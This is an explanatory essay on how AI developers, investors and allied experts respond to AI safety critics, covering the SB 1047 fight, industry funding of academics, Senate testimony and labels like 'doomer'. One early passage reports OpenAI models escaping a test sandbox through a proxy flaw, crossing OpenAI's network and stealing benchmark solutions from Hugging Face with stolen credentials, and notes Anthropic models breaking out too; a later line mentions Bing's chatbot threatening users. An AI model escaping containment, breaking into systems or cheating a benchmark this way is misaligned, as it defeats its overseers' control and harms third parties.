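# How AI Developers and Their Allies Respond to Safety Critics

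## What is counter-mobilisation, and who is involved in the AI dispute?

Counter-mobilisation is organised action by the target of public criticism, or by the target's allies, to weaken the critics or block what they ask for. Tobacco companies did this when researchers linked smoking to cancer, as did chemical manufacturers after Rachel Carson published *Silent Spring*, her 1962 book on pesticides. A similar contest has developed over artificial intelligence since 2023. Safety critics (people or groups who publicly warn of harm from AI or its infrastructure and ask for limits) have found a large audience. Some frontier developers (companies that train the most capable models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta) have organised against them, along with investors and sympathetic politicians. The term implies nothing about who is right, since a company can organise against mistaken critics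 or use shabby tactics to defend a sound position.

### The dispute from 2023 to 2026

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks, published an open letter asking AI laboratories to pause training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. No major laboratory announced a pause. In May the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy nonprofit, published a one-sentence statement calling for the risk of extinction from AI to be treated as a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed it, which has made it awkward for their companies to dismiss the concern.

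Governments then became involved. President Biden signed an executive order on AI in October 2023, and the European Union adopted its AI Act in 2024. California's legislature passed SB 1047, a bill that would have required safety precautions for the largest models and exposed their developers to lawsuits over catastrophic harm. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024. A year later he signed SB 53, a milder law that requires large developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents. By late 2025, according to Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?*, the Trump administration had rescinded Biden's order and the EU was preparing to dilute and delay its act.

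On 16 July 2026 Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, disclosed that an autonomous AI agent had broken into its systems. The company did not know whose agent it was. Five days later OpenAI announced that its own models were responsible, The Record reported in *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. OpenAI (2026) said it had been testing GPT-5.6 Sol and a stronger unreleased model on a benchmark of hacking skill, with their usual refusals reduced. The test environment had no direct internet access, only a proxy through which the models could install software packages. The models found a previously unknown flaw in the proxy and moved through OpenAI's research network to a machine with internet access. They guessed that Hugging Face might hold the benchmark's solutions, and used stolen credentials and other previously unknown flaws to take them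 from its production database.

OpenAI had prompted these models to hack and had left off the filters that normally restrain them, so the episode is a poor guide to how its public products behave. It had also intended to keep the models inside the test but failed. At about the same time, Anthropic disclosed break-outs by its own models.

On 8 September, Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, resigned from Anthropic. He wrote on X that Anthropic and OpenAI were "gambling with our lives" in a race towards AI that improves itself. His posts reached more than 100 million people overnight, according to Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026), and Senator Bernie Sanders promised a bill to pause AI development. Coxon's first-hand evidence was more limited than this attention might suggest. He had worked at the two companies for three years in total, but at Anthropic for only four months. According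 to Mint's summary of an interview, *Researcher Jacob Coxon who warned 'AI could kill us all'*, he said he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to beat competitors. He feared what the pressure to win would lead to.

A public reply from his colleague Evan Hubinger probably did more for Coxon's credibility than anything in Coxon's own posts. Hubinger leads alignment science at Anthropic, which is research on making AI systems do what people intend. In the reply, quoted in International Business Times' *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits*, he agreed with Coxon and put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade above 10%. He added that current models are not an extinction threat, and that Anthropic does not yet have a plan to solve the alignment problem for superintelligence.

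The writer Zvi Mowshowitz, who sympathises with the critics, listed the official actions that followed in his newsletter, thezvi: a Senate subcommittee hearing on "rogue AI", a Federal Trade Commission investigation of both companies, and a subpoena from California's attorney general to OpenAI.

### Why movements provoke opposition

Sociologists have observed that movements tend to produce their own opponents. Mayer Zald and Bert Useem argued in 1987 that a movement creates grievances when it attacks established interests and raises other people's costs, and that organisers can build an opposing cause out of those grievances. In 1996, David Meyer and Suzanne Staggenborg defined countermovements as networks that are concerned with many of the same issues as a movement, make competing claims on the state, and compete with it for press and public attention. Brulle and Aronczyk (2019) use this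 definition in *Environmental Countermovements* to describe the opposition to climate policy in the United States.

Meyer and Staggenborg argue that a countermovement is likely to arise when the movement shows signs of success, its goals threaten the interests of some part of the population, and powerful allies are available to the people under threat. Brulle (2020), in *Denialism*, gives elites a larger role, arguing that those whose interests are at stake foster the countermovement themselves.

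The conditions fit AI fairly well, although Leading the Future, the industry's main election-spending network, launched in August 2025, months after the critics had lost Biden's order. By then the threat to the developers came from the states. In July 2025 the Senate had voted 99 to 1 to remove from a budget bill a provision meant to hold back state AI laws, and SB 53 was on its way through California's legislature. The developers' interests were at stake, since even SB 1047 would have exposed them to lawsuits, and a pause of the kind Sanders wants would stop the frontier developers' main line of work. The developers also had an ally in an administration keen to win a technological race with China.

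It is harder to tell whether money or conviction drives such opposition. Brulle and Aronczyk cite an older view that countermovements typically represent the economic interests a movement challenges, but they only partly accept it in the case of climate. They describe the opposition to climate policy as a mix of loosely coordinated groups, some of which protect a market while others sincerely believe in small government.

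Furuta and Bromley (2025), in *Globalizing opposition to pro-environmental institutions*, tested the economic explanation. They recorded where organisations opposed to climate action existed in more than 160 countries between 1990 and 2018, and compared this with each country's economy and environmental policies. Such organisations were more likely to exist in countries with more environmental treaties, laws and agencies, but no more likely in countries with higher emissions per head, larger oil revenues or more industry. The measure is crude because it counts a single small think tank as much as the entire American lobby, so the result does not show who pays for the biggest campaigns. The finding still makes it plausible that some opponents of AI regulation would exist without any industry money, and that new rules will bring out more of them.

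A movement's success can also increase votes for its opponents. In *Movement-Countermovement Dynamics and Mobilizing the Electorate*, Vann (2018) studied the 2010 US Senate elections and found the largest increases in Democratic voting in counties with many rallies by the Tea Party, a conservative movement. He argues that protest signals a possible victory, which opposing organisations can then present to voters as a threat.

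Evidence from gun policy suggests that dramatic events like those of July and September 2026 help both sides recruit. *Growth and Decline of Opposing Movements* examines 26 gun-control and 29 gun-rights groups in the United States. Both sides grew during policy fights and after events that drew attention to the issue, but the side with steadier revenue sustained its growth for longer. This is one issue in one country. Still, AI companies and their investors have steadier revenue than their critics, and public attention to AI may be shallow. Polling by David Shor, which Mowshowitz reproduced, showed the importance of AI to voters rising as much in a week as in the whole previous year, to 22nd out of 39 issues.

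### The critics

The critics belong to different organisations and make different demands. Some, like Coxon and Hubinger, work inside the companies or did until recently. Others are academics, including Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who did much to invent modern neural networks and both signed the Center for AI Safety's 2023 statement.

Several small nonprofits do the political work. Encode, which began as a youth organisation, backed both California bills. The Midas Project, a watchdog, investigates AI companies and their allied groups. Part of the AI safety movement overlaps with effective altruism, a philanthropic movement that seeks to do the most good per dollar. Effective altruism has funded much AI safety work, and opponents strongly emphasise the connection.

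Until recently most safety advocates preferred what Transformer calls an "inside game", taking jobs in laboratories, government and think tanks. PauseAI, which activists set up in 2023 to campaign for a halt to frontier AI development, held street protests instead. It forbids its members to do anything illegal. Stop AI, a smaller group that wants to prevent superintelligence from ever being built, has favoured civil disobedience.

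Other critics have objections that have little to do with extinction. Some point to present harms such as biased software, copied artwork, lost jobs and surveillance. Some sceptics see the talk of catastrophe as a way for companies to make their products seem all-powerful. Local opponents of data centres object to the water and electricity the buildings use.

The camps sometimes march together. Early in 2026 about 300 people walked past the London offices of OpenAI, Meta and Google in a protest that PauseAI organised with Pull the Plug, a new British group that wants citizens' assemblies to decide how AI develops. Transformer's *'Scream if you want to move slower!'* describes picture-book illustrators and a man worried about extinction in the same crowd, and says a PauseAI protest the previous summer drew only a few dozen people.

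Some safety advocates dislike this broadening. Minh Nguyen, a former climate activist who now works on AI safety, told Transformer that passionate people who poorly understand the situation would overwhelm such an alliance, and that the two sides cannot agree on data-centre water use. Others fear that a mass movement would turn AI into a partisan issue, as happened with climate change. Vann's finding gives that fear some support.

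### The responders

The frontier developers are the obvious targets of criticism, but they respond to it in different ways, and other groups respond too. Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm with large holdings in AI, has been among the most determined opponents of regulation. Trade associations such as TechNet and Chamber of Progress lobbied against SB 1047. Allied experts, meaning specialists who publicly support the developers' position, include company employees and independent academics who think the critics are wrong. Officials also take part. In December 2025, President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court.

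Two kinds of American organisation spend political money in this dispute. A super PAC is a political committee that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but must name its donors. A dark money group is a nonprofit that can spend on politics without naming its donors. Leading the Future runs super PACs, and Build American AI is its affiliated nonprofit.

OpenAI and Anthropic are on different sides of this spending. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, gave $25 million to Leading the Future; OpenAI says he gave it in a personal capacity. Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, which campaigns for AI safeguards, and had earlier endorsed SB 53. "The industry" is therefore often too broad a label. Coxon criticises Anthropic, but the company also funds some of the people who want stricter rules, which complicates most arguments about who is funding whom.

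### Ways to answer a critic

A company facing a public warning can respond in several ways. It can ignore the critic, as the AI laboratories largely did with the request for a six-month pause. It can dispute the evidence or put forward experts who disagree. It can attack the critic's motives, money or character, as the chemical industry did to Carson. It can apply pressure through courts or employers. Landowners and industries in the American West became known for suing environmental activists to burden them with legal costs, and some nonprofits saw the same purpose in the subpoenas that OpenAI sent them in 2025. It can also outspend the critic on advertising, lobbying and elections.

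The remaining two options look friendlier. A company can concede by changing what it does or accepting a rule. After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI imposed stricter controls on its research infrastructure and said they would slow its work. A company can also absorb its critics by hiring them, funding their research and adopting their vocabulary. Absorption is the hardest option to judge because safety researchers inside the laboratories have won computing power for their work, but their presence may also reassure the public while development continues at full speed, a concern known as "safetywashing". Coxon makes a similar complaint about Anthropic. He thinks the company understands the stakes and races anyway because it trusts nobody else to act responsibly.

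Organisations rarely use just one kind of response. Brulle writes that when studies in the early twentieth century showed that lead was poisonous, the American lead industry's trade association ran a single campaign in which it sponsored research that favoured lead, disputed reports of poisoning and intimidated scientists. We would hope that any company under criticism would argue its case or make concessions, so we can learn very little from the fact that it responded until we look at the content of its response.

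### Three tests

To help sort fair responses from unfair ones, readers can ask whether the claim about the critic is accurate, whether it is relevant to the critic's argument, and whether its sponsor is disclosed.

The claim that Coxon raised the alarm to push up the value of his Anthropic shares is inaccurate, because employees must stay six months before their shares vest and he left after four. The claim that he barely knew the company is closer to the truth, and it matters for anything he reports about conduct inside Anthropic, where the public has to take his word. But it has little bearing on his argument that companies under pressure to race will skip steps in oversight, which anyone can assess without trusting him. A critic's motives generally matter more when the case rests on testimony than when its premises are public.

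The same questions apply to what critics say about the companies. An economic forecast can be right even if Andreessen Horowitz paid for it, but readers who know who paid have a reason to check its assumptions. Disclosure therefore matters even when a claim is true, because readers who don't know about the sponsor don't have that reason to check. Some people also suspected that Coxon had a hidden sponsor. The journalist Garrison Lovely replied in his newsletter Obsolete that no astroturf campaign, meaning publicity that poses as spontaneous opinion, could get 100 million views in a day, and that the AI industry would have a better image if one could. This is a reasonable argument that a hidden campaign is unlikely, but it doesn't show whether anyone helped Coxon.

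## How do companies use experts to answer expert warnings?

When scientists warn the public about a product, people give little weight to the maker's denials because they know it wants to sell the product. A scientist who disputes the warning is much more useful to the company. Some companies have paid for research and chosen which questions to fund, which amounts to funded doubt. Others have publicised scientists who already agreed with them, which is more fairly called a sincere alliance. Outsiders often cannot tell which of these a company is doing, and it may well do both.

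### Tobacco and nuclear power

In 1952 *Reader's Digest*, then a leading source of medical information for Americans, published an article on studies that linked smoking to lung cancer. Cigarette sales fell for the first time since the Depression. The tobacco companies responded in 1954 with "A Frank Statement to Cigarette Smokers", a full-page advertisement in more than 400 newspapers that reached an estimated 43 million readers. The company presidents who signed it called people's health a responsibility "paramount to every other consideration" and promised to work closely with public health experts. *The Grey Hoodie Project* (Abdalla and Abdalla, 2021) recounts that the companies privately accepted the studies' findings.

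The tobacco industry also set up a research committee, later the Council for Tobacco Research, and put distinguished scientists on its advisory board. By 1986 the council had awarded more than $130 million in grants and could point to nearly 2,600 published papers, and much of this was sound science. But lawyers usually decided which projects to fund, and they turned down proposals that acknowledged that nicotine is addictive or that smoking is dangerous. Most of the money went to questions unrelated to the health effects of tobacco, such as the basic science of cancer. Some went to research on other possible causes of lung disease, such as keeping pet birds. The industry could therefore bias the evidence without any grantee reporting a false result. It also used the grants as evidence of its good character. At a trial in Mississippi in 1990, jurors saw a list of the universities and medical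 schools that the council supported. The public learned the council's real purpose only through litigation in the 1990s.

Unlike cigarettes, nuclear power had many eminent scientists who believed in it. In January 1975, soon after the oil embargo and during a dispute over reactor safety, the physicist Hans Bethe and some thirty other scientists declared that they saw no reasonable alternative to more nuclear power. About a third of the signatories were Nobel laureates. Bethe had led the theoretical division at Los Alamos during the war and had since campaigned for a ban on nuclear tests and against missile defences, so critics could not easily dismiss him as a mouthpiece for the utilities, but the industry still benefited from his support. Later that year the Union of Concerned Scientists, a group critical of reactor safety, gathered more than 2,000 scientists' signatures for a sharp cut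 in new reactor construction.

Bethe, a Nobel laureate in physics, was sincere, but he was not an authority on everything in the statement. He knew reactor physics about as well as anyone alive, and his word on how a reactor might fail deserved great weight. But whether the country had a reasonable alternative to nuclear power depended on coal, oil prices and how much energy Americans were willing to save, and his expertise in physics was little help on those matters.

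### What California's SB 1047 required

The best-documented AI case is the fight over SB 1047, the California bill that Governor Newsom vetoed in September 2024. According to Brookings' *Misrepresentations of California's AI safety bill* (2024), the final text covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train or more than $10 million to adapt. Their developers would have had to take reasonable care to prevent catastrophes, such as a weapon causing mass casualties or a cyberattack on critical infrastructure causing over $500 million in damage.

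In practice this meant writing and following a safety protocol, publishing a redacted version, and having outside auditors check compliance every year. Developers also had to be able to shut down any copy of the model under their control. They could decide most of the protocol's details themselves. After Anthropic asked for a change, the bill let the attorney general sue only once a catastrophe had happened or was imminent. Brookings considers this a significant weakening, and points out that ordinary negligence law already requires AI developers to take reasonable care.

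Fortune (2024) reported that the state Senate passed the bill 32 to 1 in May 2024. Lobbying grew much fiercer over the summer, and famous scientists joined both sides. Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, a Berkeley professor who co-wrote the standard textbook on AI, wrote to California's leaders in support. Yann LeCun, who shared computing's Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, opposed the bill. So did Andrew Ng, a co-founder of the research team Google Brain, and Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford professor whose ImageNet collection of labelled pictures helped start the boom in neural networks. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee, told The Nation (2024) that he backed the bill and did not expect it to stifle AI progress.

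Andreessen Horowitz put up a campaign website with a form letter for voters to send to their representatives. It also wrote to Scott Wiener, the state senator behind the bill, that the bill would hinder innovation and investment (Andreessen Horowitz, 2024). That prediction might have proved right, but some of the factual claims that opponents made about the bill were wrong.

### False and disputed claims about the bill

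The clearest false claim was that developers could go to jail "simply for failing to anticipate misuse of their software", which start-up founders wrote in a letter organised by Y Combinator, an investor in young companies. Transformer's *Tech companies are trying to kill California's AI regulation bill* reported that Wiener called this "categorically false". The bill at one stage required developers to submit their safety protocols under penalty of perjury, but perjury in California means stating something one knows to be untrue, so a wrong forecast about a model would not count. Some people worried that an ambitious prosecutor could misuse the provision, and legislators eventually replaced it with civil liability.

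A group of Caltech researchers objected that nobody could guarantee the safety of every possible use of a model. They were right, but the bill did not require such a guarantee. The draft at the time required "reasonable assurance" and stated that this did not mean full or practical certainty. Legislators later changed the standard to "reasonable care", which has centuries of precedent and is probably less strict. Brookings thinks the misreading contributed to the change. If so, the mistake weakened the bill even before the veto.

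Li wrote in Fortune that "budding coders and entrepreneurs" could not predict every use of their models, and Andreessen Horowitz claimed that the bill applied to people who adapt models, regardless of training cost. Both overlooked the bill's thresholds, which excluded start-ups and university laboratories. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and frequent critic of the AI industry, told Li in an open letter, *Dear Fei-Fei*, that her account did not match his understanding of the bill and that she offered no real alternative. A better version of her worry is that a start-up that never trains a large model may still build on one that Meta gives away, and would suffer if Meta stopped.

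Li's claim that the shutdown requirement would destroy open-source AI is harder to judge. Open-source developers let anyone download a model's internal workings, and cannot switch off the copies afterwards. When she wrote, an amendment had already limited the requirement to copies the developer controls, but another clause still applied it to "a covered model" without that limit. The final amendments removed the ambiguity. Brookings accepts that the bill could still have discouraged open releases, because users can strip the safeguards from such models in 45 minutes for less than $2.50, and a jury might find it careless to release a dangerous one.

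### Who had a stake in SB 1047

Most people following the debate would have known that LeCun was chief AI scientist at Meta, which opposed the bill. It was also public knowledge that Ng ran AI Fund, which creates and finances start-ups, and had joined Amazon's board in April 2024.

Li's case is more awkward because she had founded World Labs, a start-up backed by Andreessen Horowitz. The journalist Garrison Lovely pointed out in *With Newsom's veto, big tech beats democracy* that neither Fortune, which published her op-ed, nor the members of Congress who relied on it mentioned the company. There is no evidence that the money shaped her opinion. Researchers without such investors shared her concern for open-source AI, and she called the bill "well-meaning". Still, Fortune's readers could not have known from the page that she had founded a company whose investor was leading the campaign.

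Li's op-ed then spread among the bill's opponents. CalChamber, the state's main business lobby, promoted it the next day in *'Godmother of AI' Warns SB 1047 AI Bill Restricts Innovation*. Several California members of Congress cited Li in a letter against the bill. Nancy Pelosi, the former Speaker of the House, cited both Li and the letter, and OpenAI then cited Pelosi and the other representatives, as Lovely traces in *Lies and deception*. The governor could have counted these as separate objections, even though the later ones relied on the earlier ones. Wiener replied to one signatory, Representative Zoe Lofgren, in *Response to Your Letter Regarding California Senate Bill 1047* (2024). He called some of her claims factually inaccurate and said he had not heard of her concerns before the letter arrived.

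Supporters of the bill also had ties to AI companies. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, one of the groups behind the bill. He also advised Elon Musk's company xAI on safety and owned shares in an AI company. After opponents accused him of a conflict of interest, he gave away equity worth about $20 million, according to the blog Astral Codex Ten, whose author sided with him. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told Newsom that some framework of this kind was essential, but Fortune (2024) reported that the company remained wary of broad enforcement and heavy reporting requirements.

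It is hard to say how much any of this affected the veto. In his message to the state Senate, Newsom (2024) repeated none of the false claims. One of his objections was almost the reverse of the complaint about small developers. He argued that a bill covering only the largest models could give the public a false sense of security while smaller, specialised models became just as dangerous. He also disliked its strict standards for even basic uses of a large model. He rejected the view that there was no problem to solve, and asked for rules based on "empirical evidence and science". He had another reason to be careful, because by his own count California was home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies.

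Newsom then proposed that a group of researchers led by Li develop new safeguards. Fortune's report on the proposal (2024) did mention World Labs and the $230 million it had raised.

### Industry money in universities

To find out how common such ties are, Abdalla and Abdalla searched the CVs and web pages of 267 research professors of computer science at MIT, Stanford, Berkeley and Toronto for evidence of funding from 14 large technology companies. They could determine the funding of 149 professors, and 77 of these, or 52%, had received a grant or award directly from one of the companies. When they also counted doctoral funding and past jobs, including internships and consulting, 84% had some financial tie. Among professors who had published on the ethics of AI between January 2015 and April 2020, 58% of those with known funding had received money directly, and 32 out of 33 had some tie.

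These percentages leave out professors whose web pages gave too little information. If none of those professors had taken company money, the 52% figure would fall to 29%, and the 58% for ethics researchers to 39%. Professors who worked on AI of any kind had direct funding at the same rate as the ethics researchers, 48 out of 83, so the companies seem to have been paying for AI research in general rather than singling out people who study its harms.

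Abdalla and Abdalla acknowledge that four elite universities cannot represent all of academia. They also do not claim that technology companies intend to influence research, because no court has forced those companies to open their files, as courts did with tobacco companies. They argue that funding can influence research without any such intent, since researchers who want a grant will drift towards questions the funder likes. This is plausible, and studies in other fields have found that industry funding biases research. But Abdalla and Abdalla did not compare the conclusions of funded and unfunded professors, which would test this directly. Their strongest evidence is leaked documents in which Google told its own scientists to "strike a positive tone" in papers on certain subjects.

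The companies now produce a good part of the evidence themselves. The newer figures cover this research more than funding. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) reports that Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Meta were all among the twenty organisations with the most accepted papers at the 2023 meeting of NeurIPS, the largest machine learning conference.

When almost everyone in a field has some tie to the industry, a tie alone is a poor guide to whom to believe. Hinton worked at Google for a decade and left in 2023 so that he could talk about the dangers of AI without considering how this affected the company. Google itself once cast doubt on a watchdog's critical research because Oracle, a competitor, had paid for it.

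### Expert witnesses in the Senate

Legislators also call experts to testify themselves. In *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, Leach (2026) analysed 15 hours of testimony from six "Oversight of AI" hearings that a US Senate subcommittee held in 2023 and 2024. Leach sorted the statements into themes and identified three ideas that industry witnesses and senators shared: AI will bring enormous benefits, its development is inevitable, and American companies must build it in line with American values.

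The first theme is the most persuasive, because the wording changed when a senator repeated a witness's claim. Sam Altman of OpenAI testified that his company's tools might one day help to cure cancer, but that current systems could not yet do so. At a later hearing the subcommittee's chairman, Richard Blumenthal, listed curing cancer among AI's "enormously productive uses" without that qualification.

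The evidence is weaker for Leach's argument that industry witnesses dominated the hearings and that senators took up their ideas. Leach counts ten industry representatives among sixteen participants in the text, but the appendix lists 21 witnesses and places only eight of them wholly in the technology industry, though that is still more than in any other group. Three more have mixed labels, including Bengio and Marcus, who are not allies of the large AI companies.

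The order of events also casts doubt on the idea that senators borrowed their language from industry. Senator Cory Booker said at the first hearing that nobody could put the genie back in the bottle, but the Nvidia executive whom Leach quotes using the same metaphor testified at the third. Booker may have picked it up from industry elsewhere, or both men may have used a cliché independently. Leach's method can show that the two groups talked alike, but not who persuaded whom.

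### Asking for evidence first

Many others shared Newsom's demand for evidence in 2024. Lofgren and her colleagues wrote that there was little scientific evidence of mass casualties from advanced models. Martin Casado, a partner at Andreessen Horowitz, wanted no new rules until researchers understood the risks that AI adds to those of existing computer systems. Li and sixteen other academics argued in *A Path for Science- and Evidence-Based AI Policy* that policies which commit a government heavily should meet a high standard of evidence. Casper and colleagues describe them as a loose coalition whose members often disagree, and think their shared demand for evidence can do harm.

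They argue that companies know most about their own systems and publish what suits them. When Microsoft's Bing chatbot began threatening users in 2023, the company fixed it but never published a report on what had gone wrong. Some harms are also hard to measure in a laboratory. A good safety record can mislead people too. The space shuttle Challenger's nine flights without disaster helped lead engineers to neglect safety warnings before the tenth launch, which destroyed it. So a government that waits for evidence may be waiting for something that companies have no reason to supply, or that convinces people only after an accident.

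Casper and colleagues also point out that opponents of action on tobacco, acid rain, the ozone layer and climate change all asked for more research first. They print three similar-sounding quotations without attribution and invite readers to guess the sources, which are a cancer doctor who testified to Congress about tobacco in 1965, a climate sceptic in 1990, and Lofgren's letter about SB 1047. But a sentence that was an evasion in 1965, when the studies on smoking were already strong, can be a fair description of a subject with few studies. The resemblance is a reason to check the evidence, but it doesn't show how strong that evidence is.

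The most useful part of Casper and colleagues' argument is their distinction between substantive rules and process rules. Substantive rules limit what developers may do, for example by forbidding a certain use. Process rules govern how developers go about it, for example by making them register large models, assess risks, report incidents or protect whistleblowers. Casper and colleagues accept that ignorance can be a legitimate reason to delay substantive rules, but they think it is a reason to adopt process rules, because these produce the missing information.

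Early rules can still be wrong, as SB 1047 shows. In May 2024 the draft would have let someone alter another developer's model indefinitely without taking over the liability. An early version also defined the covered models by computing power alone, which would have caught smaller companies as computing became cheaper. Legislators fixed both faults after months of scrutiny by people with commercial interests, among others. Newsom's complaint about thresholds also has some support among researchers, who warn that the cost of training is a poor guide to danger. Casper and colleagues reply that it may be the only workable guide until governments can test models properly, and that accidental paperwork for a few companies is a negligible burden, though they don't estimate its size. They also concede that the information from process rules could lead to stricter rules later, but think a democracy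 should not avoid gathering information for that reason.

The two camps agree more than their rhetoric suggests. Li and her co-authors also called for a registry, testing and incident reporting, though they did not say what regulators should do about them. In June 2025 the California group that Li helped to lead recommended more transparency from developers, and three months later Newsom signed SB 53, which mostly regulates developers' procedures. The demand for evidence delayed regulation in California by a year and weakened it, but did not prevent it. The evidence has also changed since 2024, because OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. They did far less than $500 million of damage, but Lofgren's remark about how little evidence there was would be harder to write today. The public learned that the models were OpenAI's only when the company said so, which fits the complaint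 that outsiders depend on companies for information.

Casper and colleagues were also right to ask who was calling for evidence. Five of the seventeen academics, including Li and Meta's vice president for AI research, had positions at companies that regulation might affect, but the article listed only their universities. In October 2024 the article gained a note that several authors had unlisted affiliations, but the note did not name them.

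Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026), in *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, used language models to extract the sources cited in 2,664 comments that organisations and individuals sent to federal agencies on 40 AI matters. Although some companies want policy to follow evidence, comments from universities and civil society groups contained more than twice as many citations as business comments of equal length. Universities cited research articles about eight times as often as businesses did.

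The business category includes every sort of company, so this finding is not specific to frontier developers. A company may also know things from experience that it cannot cite, and Tran and colleagues did not check whether the citations supported the claims. They found little sign that businesses swamp regulators with technical material, which some scholars had feared. But they think the thin sourcing conflicts with the industry's calls for evidence-based policy. Trade associations cited legal and government sources more often than individual companies did, which suggests that companies rely on these associations to make some of their sourced arguments.

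### Experts who disagree for other reasons

Money cannot explain most of the disagreement about catastrophic risk. Estimates of the probability that AI causes an existential catastrophe, or P(doom), run from 99% for the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy to effectively zero for LeCun. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) surveyed 111 people with training or professional experience in machine learning and found two clusters of belief. One group sees AI as a tool that people can always switch off, while the other expects advanced systems to develop drives of their own, such as self-preservation. Still, 77% of respondents thought technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, although 43% also thought people generally overstate them.

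Field asked people to rate from 1 to 5 how strongly they agreed that catastrophic risks are overstated. Academics averaged 3.27, industry staff 3.57 and safety researchers 1.57. Answers varied far more with whether someone worked on safety than with whether they worked for a company. However, the safety group had only about ten people, most of them from the fellowship programme that funded the survey. Only about one in ten of the people Field emailed replied, and those interested in the subject were probably more likely to do so.

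Field suggests that some scepticism comes from unfamiliarity with the safety literature. He found that 63% of respondents had never heard of "instrumental convergence" or had only heard of it. This is the idea that AI systems with very different goals would share some intermediate ones, such as staying switched on. Respondents who knew the term were less likely to call the risks overstated, but the correlation was only −0.23, which accounts for about 5% of the variation in answers. The cause could also run the other way, because people who find an idea far-fetched seldom read up on it. When Field had respondents read a short text, in some cases by Russell, their opinions barely changed.

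Some arguments against the existential-risk view have nothing to do with financial interests. Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, reconstructed three of them from newspapers, blogs and interviews. One is that talk of extinction distracts from present harms such as bias and misinformation. The researchers allow that there may be some trade-offs between the two, but they found little sign of distraction, since politicians who discussed catastrophe went on legislating about deepfakes and discrimination. Newsom, for example, signed bills on current harms the same month he vetoed SB 1047.

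Another argument is that AI becomes dangerous only through human failings such as recklessness or malice, so society should work on those. Swoboda and colleagues agree that this would reduce many risks. But if every disaster ultimately counts as a human failing, the advice is empty, and finding out which failings matter most may require studying the extreme scenarios that the argument is used to dismiss.

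The third argument is that humanity will pass many checkpoints at which it could stop. The psychologist Steven Pinker advises against building a malevolent, tamper-proof computer in the first place. Others point out that an AI would depend on people for electricity and chips. Swoboda and colleagues accept that choices made before a superintelligence exists could matter a great deal, but they doubt the later checkpoints, because a system much better than people at planning and persuasion could probably get round them. This reply works only if such a system is possible, which Field's two clusters disagree about. A sceptic who thinks of AI as a tool will say that the definition of superintelligence already assumes the conclusion. Uuk, a co-author, works for the Future of Life Institute, which organised the 2023 pause letter, and the paper discloses this.

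### How much an affiliated expert's word should count

As in Coxon's case, an expert's ties matter only when people have to take the expert's word. Anyone could check Li's claims about who the bill covered against its text, so her ties to World Labs are irrelevant to those claims. Most readers could not assess her prediction about open-source AI, though, so they had to decide how far to trust her.

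One way to judge an expert's testimony is to ask how likely the expert would be to say the same thing if it were false. Suppose an independent scientist would oppose a bill 80% of the time if it would harm research, and 20% of the time if it would not. Opposition is then four times as likely if the bill is harmful, so a listener should take it seriously. If an investor in the scientist's company stands to lose from the bill, the figures might be 90% and 60%. Opposition is then only one and a half times as likely if the bill is harmful, so the testimony still counts, but for much less. These numbers are invented, and the real discount will vary from person to person.

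By the same reasoning, a list of experts is weak evidence. When researchers are as divided as Field's survey suggests, a lobby can find sincere and eminent people to oppose almost any rule, good or bad. The ratio is then close to one, and the listener learns almost nothing about the rule's merits from the list. Chamber of Progress' *SB 1047 Pushes Tech Innovation out of CA* is one such list, quoting Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of Answer.AI, and several other researchers. Their arguments may be good, but the number of researchers quoted is not evidence against the bill. Surveys are a better guide to how opinion divides, even with response rates as low as Field's.

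Testimony against the speaker's own interest deserves extra weight. Evan Hubinger had little to gain at Anthropic by publicly backing Coxon's warning. His support deserves less of that extra weight if, as some sceptics suspect, talk of danger also helps to sell Anthropic as the responsible laboratory. Testimony from safety researchers whose grants depend on the danger being real also deserves less weight.

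An expert's authority has limits even without a conflict of interest. LeCun and Hinton are both well worth listening to on what neural networks can do, but they disagree, so neither one's reputation can settle the question. Neither is an authority on how a California jury would interpret reasonable care, and a lawyer with no reputation in AI would have been a better witness on that point.

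## Why are AI critics called doomers or extremists?

Judging Geoffrey Hinton's warnings requires weighing arguments about what neural networks can do. Calling him a "doomer" avoids that work, because the word describes a temperament and suggests that gloomy people make gloomy forecasts whatever the evidence. "Cult" suggests that members of a movement believe things because their friends do, and "extremist" associates a speaker with people who commit violence. Such labels may be irrelevant to the argument even when they are accurate.

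Labels also lump together people who disagree. "Doomer" reasonably describes Roman Yampolskiy, whose P(doom) is 99%. It fits someone whose estimate is 10% less well, and it hardly applies to someone living near a planned data centre who worries about the water supply.

In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) used language models to break down what guests on Lex Fridman's podcast said about AI into facts, forecasts, definitions, causal claims and values. On extinction, optimists and pessimists differed mainly in their forecasts and causal claims, and seldom over current facts. Yampolskiy and Yann LeCun, for example, both treat human extinction as unacceptable and agree on what AI can do today, but they disagree about how quickly it will improve and whether people could recover from a failure.

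The guests of one podcast are not a representative sample of the public, and the reasons people give aloud may not be why they believe something. Temperament could still explain why a forecast convinces one person and not another, but it is not evidence of which forecast is right.

### Where "doomer" and "cult" came from

"Doomer" is older than the AI dispute. In the 2000s, people on internet forums used it for those who expected oil shortages to bring down industrial civilisation, some of whom accepted the name. The cult comparison is also old. Science fiction fans were joking in the 1990s that the arrival of superintelligence was "the Rapture for nerds".

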